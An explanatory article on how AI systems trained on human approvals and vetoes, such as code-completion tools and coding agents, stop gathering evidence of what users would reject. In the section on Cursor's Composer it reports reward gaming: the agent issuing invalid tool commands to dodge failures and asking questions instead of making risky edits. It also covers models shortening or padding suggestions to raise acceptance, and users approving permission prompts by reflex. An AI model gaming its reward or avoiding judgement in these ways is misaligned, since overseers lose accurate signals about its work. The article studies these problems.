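# How AI systems that learn from human vetoes stop learning what people would reject

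## How do an AI's proposals change when it learns from human vetoes?

Many AI systems suggest an action that a person then allows or refuses. A code editor suggests the next line, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. A shopping assistant fills a basket and waits for approval before it pays. Each refusal, or veto, is a small piece of evidence about what people want, and developers can train the system on vetoes so that it makes fewer suggestions that people turn down. This method is attractive because users provide the training data in the course of their ordinary work. But a system that rarely suggests anything objectionable also rarely gets evidence of what people object to, so it may keep avoiding things that they have since come to want.

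An AI agent might, for example, draft purchases for the manager of a small office. MangoApps, a workplace software vendor, already sells an agent that drafts purchase requests but has no tool for approving or rejecting them. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, which presents a web-browsing agent, lists submitting an order among the steps for which the agent should ask for approval. The agent in the example also learns from the manager's answers.

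The agent is the *proposer*. The manager is both the *principal*, whose wishes the agent should follow, and the *reviewer*, who approves or vetoes proposals on the principal's behalf. In a larger firm, the principal is the firm itself, and the reviewer might be a department head for small sums and the finance chief for large ones.

The *boundary* separates the purchases the manager would accept from those the manager would reject. The manager has probably never written it down, and might struggle to. A $300 chair is fine and a $900 chair is not, unless it is for a colleague with a bad back. The agent has only an estimate of the boundary, based on the manager's past answers, and it can keep its proposals some distance inside that estimate, called the *margin*. If the agent's best estimate is that the manager would approve chairs up to $600, and it never drafts an order above $450, its margin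 is $150. If it could have proposed a $500 chair but did not, that chair is a *withheld proposal*, and nobody ever judged it.

### The loop

Learning from vetoes runs in a circle of four steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent drafts an order and sends it to the manager.
2. **Be judged.** The manager approves or vetoes it.
3. **Update.** Training makes the agent more likely to draft orders like the approved ones and less likely to draft orders like the vetoed ones.
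4. **Propose differently.** The altered agent drafts the next orders, so the manager's next answers concern a different set of purchases.

When an agent learns from human vetoes, its current estimates determine which examples it gets next, whereas a program that learns from a fixed set of examples gets the same ones however its estimates change.

In September 2025 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described a loop of this kind. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs on every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that the company trains the model by reinforcement learning, which gives each action a number, the reward, and adjusts the model to raise its average reward.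 Their variant lets the model vary its behaviour at random, then makes actions that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely.

The mathematics of this variant holds only for actions drawn from the version of the model being trained, so users' answers to the old version's suggestions no longer meet that condition after an update. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh answers, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time of writing. Each update uses only answers to suggestions the latest version showed.

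### From a reward to a threshold

Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a rule in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.

Suppose the chance that the programmer will accept a given suggestion is *p*. Showing it then earns, on average,

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The average reward is positive when *p* is above 25%, zero at 25% and negative below. Showing nothing always gives a reward of zero, so a model that maximises reward will show a suggestion when its estimate of *p* is at least 25% and otherwise show nothing. (At exactly 25% both choices give the same average reward; the convention here is to show the suggestion.) A designer can set any other threshold *t* by giving a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a veto, which makes the average reward *p* − *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the reward would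 be 0.1 for an acceptance and −0.9 for a veto.

Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code. The simple version still captures the principle that the penalty for a veto, relative to the reward for an acceptance, determines how much risk of refusal the system will take. An unwanted code suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment, so a low threshold is reasonable. A purchase order that a manager has to read and refuse is more of a burden, so a designer would probably set the threshold higher. If the agent's best estimate of the boundary is the point where approval and veto are equally likely, a threshold above 50% gives it a positive margin. A threshold of 25% lets it make proposals some way past that estimate.

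Jackson and colleagues describe an older way to make a system hold back, in which a small separate model decides when to show a suggestion. The programmer Parth Thakkar found one in GitHub Copilot, another code-completion tool, in 2022. It scored each situation on 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Nobody outside GitHub knew what the score measured, though Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance of acceptance. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions, and reports that the new version makes fewer suggestions and that users accept a larger share of them.

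Withheld proposals are easier to study when a separate filter blocks them, because the filter leaves a record of when it blocked something, and an engineer could go back and let some proposals through. A model trained to stay silent may leave no discarded suggestions to examine. In both cases, silence scores zero whether the user would have welcomed the suggestion or found it a nuisance, so the score doesn't show which was true.

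### A hundred candidate purchases

A simple example shows how quickly vetoes disappear. In each round, the purchasing agent has 100 candidate orders, in ten groups of ten. The manager has a 5% chance of approving each order in the first group, 15% in the second, and so on up to 95% in the tenth, and the agent estimates these chances correctly. The average chance of approval is 50%, so an agent that proposes all 100 orders should expect 50 vetoes.

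| Agent proposes when the chance of approval is at least | Proposals | Expected vetoes | Expected approvals | Approvals lost by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (everything) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 80 | 32 | 48 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 40.5 |

The 25% rule drops the two lowest groups, which would have brought 18 vetoes and only two approvals, so the manager is better off without them. The 50% rule removes another 19.5 vetoes but loses 10.5 more approvals. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, the 25% rule earns 28 points a round and the 50% rule earns 25, the same as proposing everything. A designer who judges the agent only by how few vetoes it gets would prefer the 50% rule to the 25% rule, and the 90% rule to both.

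Suppose the lowest group consists of standing desks, which the manager used to refuse nineteen times in twenty. The office then moves somewhere with more room, and the manager would now approve six desks out of ten. An agent on the 25% rule still drafts no desks, so it makes the same 80 proposals and gets, on average, the same 32 vetoes. No count or trend computed from those answers can reveal the change, because none of them is about desks. Each round the manager goes without six desks that would have won approval. An agent that proposed everything would have seen desk approvals rise from one every two rounds to six a round, and would have had strong evidence of the change almost at once.

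The agent could be wrong about desks even if the manager's wishes had never changed. If the manager had always found 60% of desks acceptable, the manager would still veto the first three about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). An agent that estimated from those three vetoes that fewer than 25% of desks were acceptable would stop proposing them, and would never collect the answers that could correct the error.

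Two assumptions make the example starker than many real systems. It treats the groups as unrelated, whereas a model that generalises might raise its estimate for desks after people approve several large tables. It also uses a hard cut-off, whereas a model that keeps some randomness will occasionally propose what it usually withholds. But if that model proposed each unpromising desk one time in a hundred, and there were ten such desks a round, people would judge only one every ten rounds on average. This feedback becomes even slower as the system gets better at avoiding vetoes.

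### One-sided feedback

Learning theorists use the term one-sided feedback when a learner finds out the right answer only for the things it accepted or proposed, never for those it passed over. They also call this apple tasting, after the model that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long set out in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that receives a sequence of apples, some of them rotten, and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out which kind an apple was only by tasting it.

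In the standard version of the problem, the learner hears the correct answer after every guess, so it can learn from both kinds of mistake. With apples, it learns only from the mistake of eating a bad one. Raman and colleagues give the everyday example of a spam filter, where people often don't check the messages it sets aside, and a more serious one from criminal justice. If a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend keeps that prisoner in custody, no one can find out whether the prediction was right.

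The purchasing agent is in the same position. A veto is like the bad taste, and a withheld order is like the discarded apple. The agent gets a veto when it proposes an order the manager doesn't want. If it withholds an order the manager would have approved, the manager loses something too, but that loss doesn't appear in the agent's training data.

Raman and colleagues assume that someone else hands the learner each apple. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which apple to consider next. They compare this to a company that reads job applications and decides whom to interview, partly to learn which features of an application to look for. This setting is closer to that of the purchasing agent, which chooses its own proposals. The learner can choose apples it is uncertain about in order to learn more, but if it uses its choice only to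 avoid rotten apples, it gains no knowledge from being able to choose.

### When few vetoes mean good control

People also adjust to vetoes that they expect. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only the bills that most lawmakers will find acceptable. All of the bills pass, but that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Few vetoes can therefore mean that control is working very well. Critics of American regulatory agencies took the rarity of congressional hearings as proof that nobody was in charge of the agencies. Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, argued that an agency that expects punishment for straying will not stray, so hearings will be rare. Since rare hearings fit both explanations,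 they looked at the caseload of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and antitrust agency, and found that it had followed the political leanings of the senators who oversaw the agency.

A low number of vetoes is ambiguous in the same way for an AI system. The system might have an accurate estimate of the limit of what people would accept, or it might keep so wide a margin that it seldom proposes anything near that limit. Bachrach and Baratz mention a related case in a footnote, the misanticipated reaction, in which someone grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants and later finds out that he was wrong. The purchasing agent may never find out, because it would need an answer to a proposal it withheld.

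The problem gets worse as the system gets better at avoiding vetoes. An agent on the 90% rule gets one veto every two rounds, and its only evidence about the other ninety candidates is how the manager responded when it still proposed them. Those old vetoes taught it which proposals to avoid, and each improvement leaves fewer new ones to show whether the lesson still holds. Something similar happens to agents that ask before acting. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that rarely asked for clarification after its user's preferences had changed, even though it was systematically wrong, because it no longer detected any ambiguity.

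## Do vetoes become rarer when deployed systems are trained on them?

Companies that tune their products on users' answers report fewer vetoes, but the office's purchasing agent could get fewer vetoes for any of three reasons. It might make better proposals because it has learned which chairs the manager likes, which has no downside for the manager. It might draft nothing when it is unsure, which can hide a change of mind, as with the standing desks. Or the manager might tire of answering and tell the agent to buy anything under $200 without asking, which lets through purchases that the manager might have vetoed.

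Nearly all the published figures concern coding tools, and most come from the companies that sell them. None of these companies measured whether its product had missed a change in what users wanted, but their figures show how far vetoes fell, and some figures help narrow down why.

### Fewer suggestions, as many acceptances

Cursor trains its Tab model directly on acceptances and vetoes. Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and that users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

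Suppose both models get the same number of chances to make a suggestion, and users accept a share *a* of the old model's suggestions. For every 100 suggestions the old model makes, users accept 100*a*. The new model makes 79, and users accept 79 × 1.28*a*, or about 101*a*. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changes, so nearly all of the reduction is in rejected suggestions.

The size of the fall in rejections depends on *a*, which Cursor did not publish. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for a similar tool from the code-editor company JetBrains. At that rate, the old model would get 70 rejections per 100 suggestions and the new one about 49, a fall of 30%. The fall would be 27% if the starting rate were 20%, and 36% if it were 40%.

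Withholding alone could account for most of this. If Cursor had kept the old model and added a perfect filter that removed 21% of suggestions, none of which a user would have accepted, the same number of acceptances would be spread over 79% as many suggestions, and the accept rate would rise by 27%. That is the most that a filter removing 21% of suggestions could raise the rate. The reported rise of 28% is slightly higher, and real filters make mistakes, so the suggestions themselves probably improved as well, but we can't tell by how much from Cursor's two figures.

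GitHub published the same two figures for three 2025 releases of next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts the next change a programmer will make to existing code. It A/B tested each release against the version then in use, giving the two versions to different users at the same time. In the table below, the companies reported the changes in suggestions and accept rate, and the other columns are calculated. The rejections column assumes that users accepted 30% of suggestions before each release.

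| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Number of acceptances | Number of rejections | Largest rise in accept rate from withholding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% | −30% | +27% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% | +13% | none |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% | −27% | +23% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% | −33% | +32% |

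The April release is a clear case of better proposals. Copilot showed more suggestions and users accepted a larger share of them, which cannot result from withholding suggestions. Under the 30% assumption, the number of rejections also rose, so users gave more evidence about the boundary than before.

Developers then complained that the feature made too many suggestions, so GitHub designed the May release to make fewer. Acceptances stayed level while rejections fell by about a quarter, much as they did at Cursor. In November, acceptances fell slightly, and that release's higher accept rate could be due entirely to withholding suggestions. GitHub also reports that the suggestions themselves improved in both releases, but these figures can't show whether they did.

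Instead of training this feature on users' vetoes, GitHub used a large reasoning model to grade suggestions against written criteria and added training examples in which the right answer was to leave the code alone. Complaints about noise pushed the product toward fewer suggestions, as a penalty for vetoes would have. But some developers had asked for a tool that jumps in at once and keeps going, and a single default setting withholds suggestions they would have welcomed.

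Developers came to reject a smaller share of the problems flagged by Bugbot, Cursor's tool for finding bugs in proposed code changes. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that in July 2025 developers fixed 52% of these problems before merging their code. By April 2026 they fixed 78%, as judged by a language model, even though Bugbot was finding more bugs. This is good evidence that Bugbot's proposals improved, but it is little evidence about learning from vetoes, because Cursor's staff had made the gains through offline experiments, keeping the changes that raised the share of problems fixed.

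Cursor has since let Bugbot write its own rules from developers' downvotes and replies. It also uses comments in which human reviewers point out bugs Bugbot missed. Such comments are evidence about proposals the system should have made but did not, and this kind of evidence is rare in this field.

### Hiding what users would reject

A cleaner way to study withholding is to leave the model that writes the suggestions unchanged and add a filter between it and the user. De Moor and colleagues did this at JetBrains, training one small model, the trigger, to decide whether to generate a suggestion and another, the filter, to decide whether to show it. Both learned from logs, with accepted suggestions labeled positive and ignored or dismissed ones labeled negative.

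In A/B tests on three programming languages, the filter raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%. Users also cancelled fewer suggestions, for instance by pressing escape, but only the 37% fall for Java was statistically significant. The same language model wrote the suggestions for both groups, so the gain came from withholding some of them. The team switched on fixed rules, such as hiding code that would not compile, along with the filter, and some of the gain came from those rules.

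With the filter, the share of all code written by the tool rather than the programmer fell by 10% to 14%, but each test had only 157 to 278 users, too few to rule out chance. A larger test of the trigger, with about 3,500 users, found a statistically significant fall of 2.4%, alongside a 2.7% rise in the accept rate. Both groups in that test already had the filter, so the 2.4% fall came from withholding slightly more suggestions on top of it. A lower share of code doesn't prove that users lost anything they wanted, since some may have accepted suggestions and deleted them later, but the accept rate would not show such a loss.

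The trigger test also shows that the arithmetic for Cursor's Tab model may be a few points off, since it assumes an equal number of chances to act. De Moor and colleagues set the trigger to block about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because what the tool does at one moment affects when it next has a chance to act.

When JetBrains wanted to train new versions of its models, its logs held user responses only to suggestions that the old models had let through, so the team had to turn those models off to collect unbiased examples. Turning off the filter made the product noticeably worse for users, so the team collected much less data for training the filter. De Moor and colleagues suspect that this shortage explains why the trigger sometimes worked better than the filter for PHP code, even though the trigger has to decide before the suggestion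 exists and the filter can look at it.

An older study, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), could directly count the accepted suggestions that a filter would have hidden. It used two weeks of logs from 535 Microsoft programmers using GitHub Copilot, who had accepted about a fifth of the 168,807 suggestions they were shown. The researchers trained models to predict acceptance, then worked out which suggestions a filter based on those predictions would have hidden. Copilot had shown all of these suggestions, so the researchers knew which ones the programmers had accepted.

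At one setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. The 5.3% they had accepted made up about 6% of all accepted suggestions, since programmers accepted only 22.5% of suggestions in the test data. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, including about a fifth of all accepted ones. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of the suggestions hidden at that setting.

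Mozannar and colleagues evaluated their filter on past data, and note that only a study with live users could show whether it makes programmers more productive. They also recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets users see a suggestion the filter has hidden. GitHub later put a minimal version of the method into Copilot. Logs collected with that filter running would contain no user responses to the suggestions it hid, so anyone who repeated the study on them could not count how many of those suggestions users would have accepted.

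### Proposals that are easy to accept

A system can also avoid vetoes by proposing less each time. A programmer may reject a ten-line suggestion because of a mistake in the seventh line, but will probably accept the first line on its own. A system that keeps to short suggestions therefore stays well inside the boundary of what people accept, even if it never declines to make one.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a reward for acceptance would favour such suggestions. They trained a model on the Copilot logs to score how likely a programmer was to accept a suggestion. Then they took 164 Python exercises with known correct solutions, cut each solution off at every point, and had the model score all the pieces. An ideal score would have been highest for the complete solution.

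When the model received only the exercise description, the cut-off points it scored highest were spread evenly across the solution. When it also received one or more lines of the solution, it tended to score cut-off points near the start of the remainder highest. In more than 60 of the 164 exercises, the highest-scoring piece was no longer than a fifth of the remaining solution, and in at least 40 it was just the first token (a word or part of a word). This bias may partly reflect the training data, since Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions. The researchers did not retrain Copilot itself on this score.

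GitHub's experience fits the warning. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which developers said did not meet their needs. GitHub now also tracks how many characters users accept and keep, and reports that a new model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

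Rewarding length can encourage padding. An early version of the new model, which GitHub trained by reinforcement learning, produced overlong completions padded with comments, and the company had to add a penalty for needless commentary. Counting retained characters does reveal when a system suggests very little, because users then have little to keep. But it cannot show whether users would have wanted the longer suggestions the system never made.

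### Questions in place of edits

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned a less obvious way to avoid vetoes. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out whole tasks. Cursor trains it in the same kind of loop as Tab and can release a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, 2026).

This training twice rewarded Composer for avoiding judgement. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands were therefore never penalized, and Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

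The other flaw was in the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward, but declining to write code could not, so Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would eventually have made asking less attractive than editing. If the flaw had been left alone, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

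Cursor's staff discovered this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise how often Composer edits. They could not have detected the problem from the reward alone, because Composer could keep its reward high by avoiding risky edits. They had to check how often Composer made proposals. The same check would be useful for any system that learns from vetoes, and it is easy to do.

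A count of proposals reveals only broad withdrawal, though. If the purchasing agent stopped proposing desks and proposed more lamps instead, its total would stay the same. Somebody would notice only if they had thought beforehand to count desks separately.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with this sort of trick, because they object when it fails to do its job, and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is persuasive when a programmer can see a bad edit, but less so when Composer asks a question instead of editing. The user may find the question slightly tedious or think it sensible, but either way cannot see the edit that Composer would otherwise have made.

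In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both changes could come from better edits or from Composer avoiding some difficult edits, so they need to be read together with the edit rate.

### Decisions that go to nobody

Vetoes can also become rarer because people stop checking what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which makes them 13 times as likely to refuse a plan as a single command.

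Anthropic's explanation is that many users approve commands by reflex, and a test with planted dangerous commands supports this. Plans also give users more to disagree with. A programmer may have strong views on how to organise a new feature but none on whether the agent may list the files in a folder. Both explanations imply that a 3% rejection rate for commands is poor evidence of how well the agent understands its user. A developer who trained an agent only on answers to permission prompts would see very few vetoes and might conclude that little was left to learn, even though users often disagreed with its plans.

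Many users have gone further and removed some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent to allowing every command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

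If users write standing rules to allow the commands they always approve, the remaining prompts should be the more doubtful ones, and an attentive reviewer would reject a larger share of them. The total number of vetoes could still fall, and a developer who watched only that total could think the agent had improved when the user was exhausted.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its subscription plans so that an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code asks the user for approval again after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Most vetoes in this mode therefore come from the classifier, not the user. The classifier can stop a dangerous action, but its blocks provide no information about changes in the user's tastes.

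Research from outside the companies supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, for example because it showed a harmless-looking command that ran a hidden script. Because the reports cover only things that went wrong, they cannot show how often automatic approval is harmless.

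For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person may have approved out of fatigue. A standing rule based on such approvals has the same weakness and lasts longer than the approvals themselves.

People can approve fewer actions individually without supervising less. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets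 this as experienced people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step in advance.

That is plausible, but the comparison has other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic points out. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

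Anthropic's figures on its own staff are better evidence of improvement. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The success rate probably would not have doubled if the agent had only been withholding difficult work or its users had stopped paying attention. Anthropic used Claude to judge both the difficulty and the success of each task, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

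Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous and regards this as a safety feature, but warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Given what happened with Composer, a rising number of questions could mean either that an agent recognizes when it is unsure or that it has learned to ask questions to avoid being judged.

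Interruptions give a developer objections that nobody asked for, which permission prompts do not. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 5% came from users who had changed their requirements partway through the task. Those users reported their change of mind as it happened, but only about work the agent had already begun.

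## How much does one approval or one veto reveal?

As vetoes become rarer, approvals make up nearly all the evidence a proposer receives. Suppose the manager has approved all of the purchasing agent's last 300 proposals. This is some evidence that the agent knows what the manager wants, and a simple calculation shows how much.

### The rule of three

If the manager would veto a share *v* of proposals like these, the chance of *n* approvals in a row is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. With *v* at 1%, the chance of 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is smaller for any higher *v*. A developer who sees 300 approvals in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the veto rate is below about 1%. For other values of *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and this approximation works well when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability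 of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they have never had a disaster with some procedure.

The 1% is the highest veto rate that is plausible after 300 approvals, and the real rate may be far lower. If all 300 orders were for the brand of printer paper the office has always bought, the developer already had good reason to expect no vetoes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such prior knowledge and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

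The rule also covers only proposals like the ones the agent made. If 12 of the 300 orders were for chairs, the manager's veto rate for chairs could be as high as 22%. If none were for desks, the rule sets no limit on the veto rate for desks. Changing the agent's threshold causes the same problem, since a looser threshold lets through orders the manager has never judged. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) finds that when an organisation releases AI answers that pass an automatic check, experts' judgements at one threshold generally cannot be reused at another.

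Statisticians can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate an upper limit on the chance that an AI system will fail in a way its testers have never seen. They weight each test result by how often the task occurs in real use, divided by how often the testers chose it. If desks were 10% of what the office needs but 1% of what the agent proposed, each answer about a desk would count ten times. But if the agent never proposed desks, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. The method excludes such cases by requiring a cap on the weights.

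Their method also relies on the chance of a new kind of failure only falling as testers discover more kinds, so that an upper limit on yesterday's rate still holds today. They point out that if the rate could change arbitrarily, past results would provide no information about the next one. A manager's veto rate can rise as well as fall, so 300 approvals spread over two years are weaker evidence than 300 from this month.

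Developers can also fool themselves by waiting for a long run of approvals. An agent with a true veto rate of 1.5% has about a 1% chance of winning approval for all of its next 300 proposals. But if the developer restarts the count after each veto, the agent will get 300 approvals in a row after about 6,100 proposals on average. Li and colleagues designed their limit to stay valid however often a developer checks it.

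### Surprise and entropy

Information theory measures how much an answer reveals by how unlikely it was. The *surprise* of an answer that had probability *q* is log₂(1/*q*) bits. Learning how a fair coin landed gives 1 bit, and learning that a one-in-eight event happened gives 3. The *entropy* of a review is the average surprise of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

| Chance of a veto | Surprise of a veto (bits) | Surprise of an approval (bits) | Entropy of the review (bits) |
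|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 39% | 1.36 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 3% | 5.06 | 0.044 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.08 |

When the agent expects a veto only 1% of the time, a veto carries more than 400 times as much information as an approval. But vetoes are so rare that the average review carries only 0.08 bits, about a twelfth of what it would carry if approval and veto were equally likely.

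Users of Claude Code reject 3% of its permission prompts and 39% of its plans, so one answer about a plan could reveal about five times as much as one answer about a prompt. This comparison uses the entropy of each answer, which is an upper limit on what the agent learns because it assumes the agent knows only the overall rejection rate. If 39% of users rejected every plan and the rest accepted every plan, an agent that knew which kind of user it had would learn nothing from the answer.

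The surprising answers, where the reviewer's decision differs from what the proposer predicted, are the *disagreement data*. In the example of the hundred candidate purchases, the agent might predict approval for any order whose chance is above 50%. If it proposes everything, it should expect 25 disagreements a round, made up of 12.5 vetoes of orders it thought the manager would approve and 12.5 approvals of orders it thought the manager would veto. If it proposes only the orders above 50%, it still gets those vetoes but none of the surprising approvals, so it has no direct evidence that it has been too cautious.

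### Finding the boundary

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, but an unpredictable answer may reveal little about the boundary. If the manager decided by tossing a fair coin, each answer would have one bit of entropy but reveal nothing about what the manager wants. To work out how much an answer reveals, we need a model of how the manager decides.

A common choice is the logistic curve, in which the chance of approval falls smoothly as the price rises:

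*p* = 1 / (1 + e^((*x* − *b*)/*s*))

Here *x* is the price of the chair, *b* is the boundary, and *s* determines how gradually approvals turn into vetoes. At the boundary, *p* is 50%. Suppose *b* is $600, as in the earlier example, and *s* is $50. The manager would then approve a $450 chair 95% of the time and a $370 chair 99% of the time.

If the boundary moved up by one dollar, the chance of approval would rise by about *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*. A single answer also varies by luck, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The information that an answer provides about *b*, which statisticians call Fisher information, is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

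*p*(1 − *p*) / *s*²

The agent learns the most from one answer when *p* is 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. At 99%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0099, about 25 times lower. The table shows how many answers the agent would need to locate the boundary with a standard error (a typical error) of $20 if it asked only about chairs at a single price.

| Price of the chair | Chance of approval | Reviews needed | Expected vetoes among them |
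|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 50% | 25 | 13 |
| $450 | 95% | about 140 | 7 |
| $370 | 99% | about 630 | 6 |

The last column shows that safe proposals use the manager's time very inefficiently but need only about half as many vetoes to locate the boundary. If only vetoes mattered, and not the manager's review time, the agent would do better to propose many cheap chairs.

But estimates made far from the boundary depend heavily on the curve having the right shape. Suppose the manager also vetoes one order in a hundred by mistake, and the agent doesn't know this. If the agent asked only about $370 chairs, the mistakes would double the vetoes it sees, and it would place the boundary near $565. If it asked only about $600 chairs, they would shift its estimate by about a dollar. The agent would also need answers at more than one price to learn *s*, which the calculation treats as known.

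### Asking about uncertain cases

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples people should label. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) introduced uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples whose predicted probability of belonging to a category is closest to 50%. Lewis and Gale wanted to sort news headlines into rare categories. If one headline in a thousand belongs to a category, 500 headlines chosen at random will usually contain none that do.

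Lewis and Gale began with three examples of each category. Their program then repeatedly chose four headlines it was unsure about, looked up their correct labels and retrained, using about a thousand labelled headlines in all. This method, uncertainty sampling, cut the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by as much as 500-fold. They compare it to training on cases that a classifier got wrong, a kind of disagreement data. When the cases have not been labelled yet, the classifier's uncertainty is used to estimate which ones it is getting wrong.

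Lewis and Gale also tested an older approach, relevance sampling, in which people label the items that the classifier rates most likely to belong to the category. A purchasing agent that proposes only the orders most likely to win approval does much the same thing. They note that relevance sampling works less well as the classifier improves and tends to select redundant examples.

Uncertainty sampling fails when a model is confidently wrong. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a classifier to find hate speech directed at religious groups, which made up just over 1% of a set of online comments. All the hate speech in the starting set targeted Muslims. Each selection method then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling. With uncertainty sampling, the final classifier found only 2% of the hate speech against other religious groups, compared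 with 17% when comments were chosen at random and 55% with the best method, which chose comments least like those already labelled. The classifier had confidently put the unfamiliar hate speech in the wrong class, so uncertainty sampling rarely selected it.

The problem doesn't always arise. When Silcock and Löwe repeated the experiment with news articles, uncertainty sampling found 90% of the articles on a topic missing from the starting set. Sports articles were apparently easy to recognise once the classifier had seen a few.

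The standing desk case is more like the hate speech case. The agent thinks the manager would veto a desk 95% of the time, so it expects a review to give it only 0.29 bits of information. But the manager would now approve 60% of desks, so the agent's average surprise would be about 2.6 bits. An agent that asked first about the cases it was least sure of would rank desks near the bottom.

### Reviewers who contradict themselves

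The calculations so far also assume that an answer reflects a settled view. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions within and across sessions over up to two weeks. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. Answers changed more often when the choice was harder.

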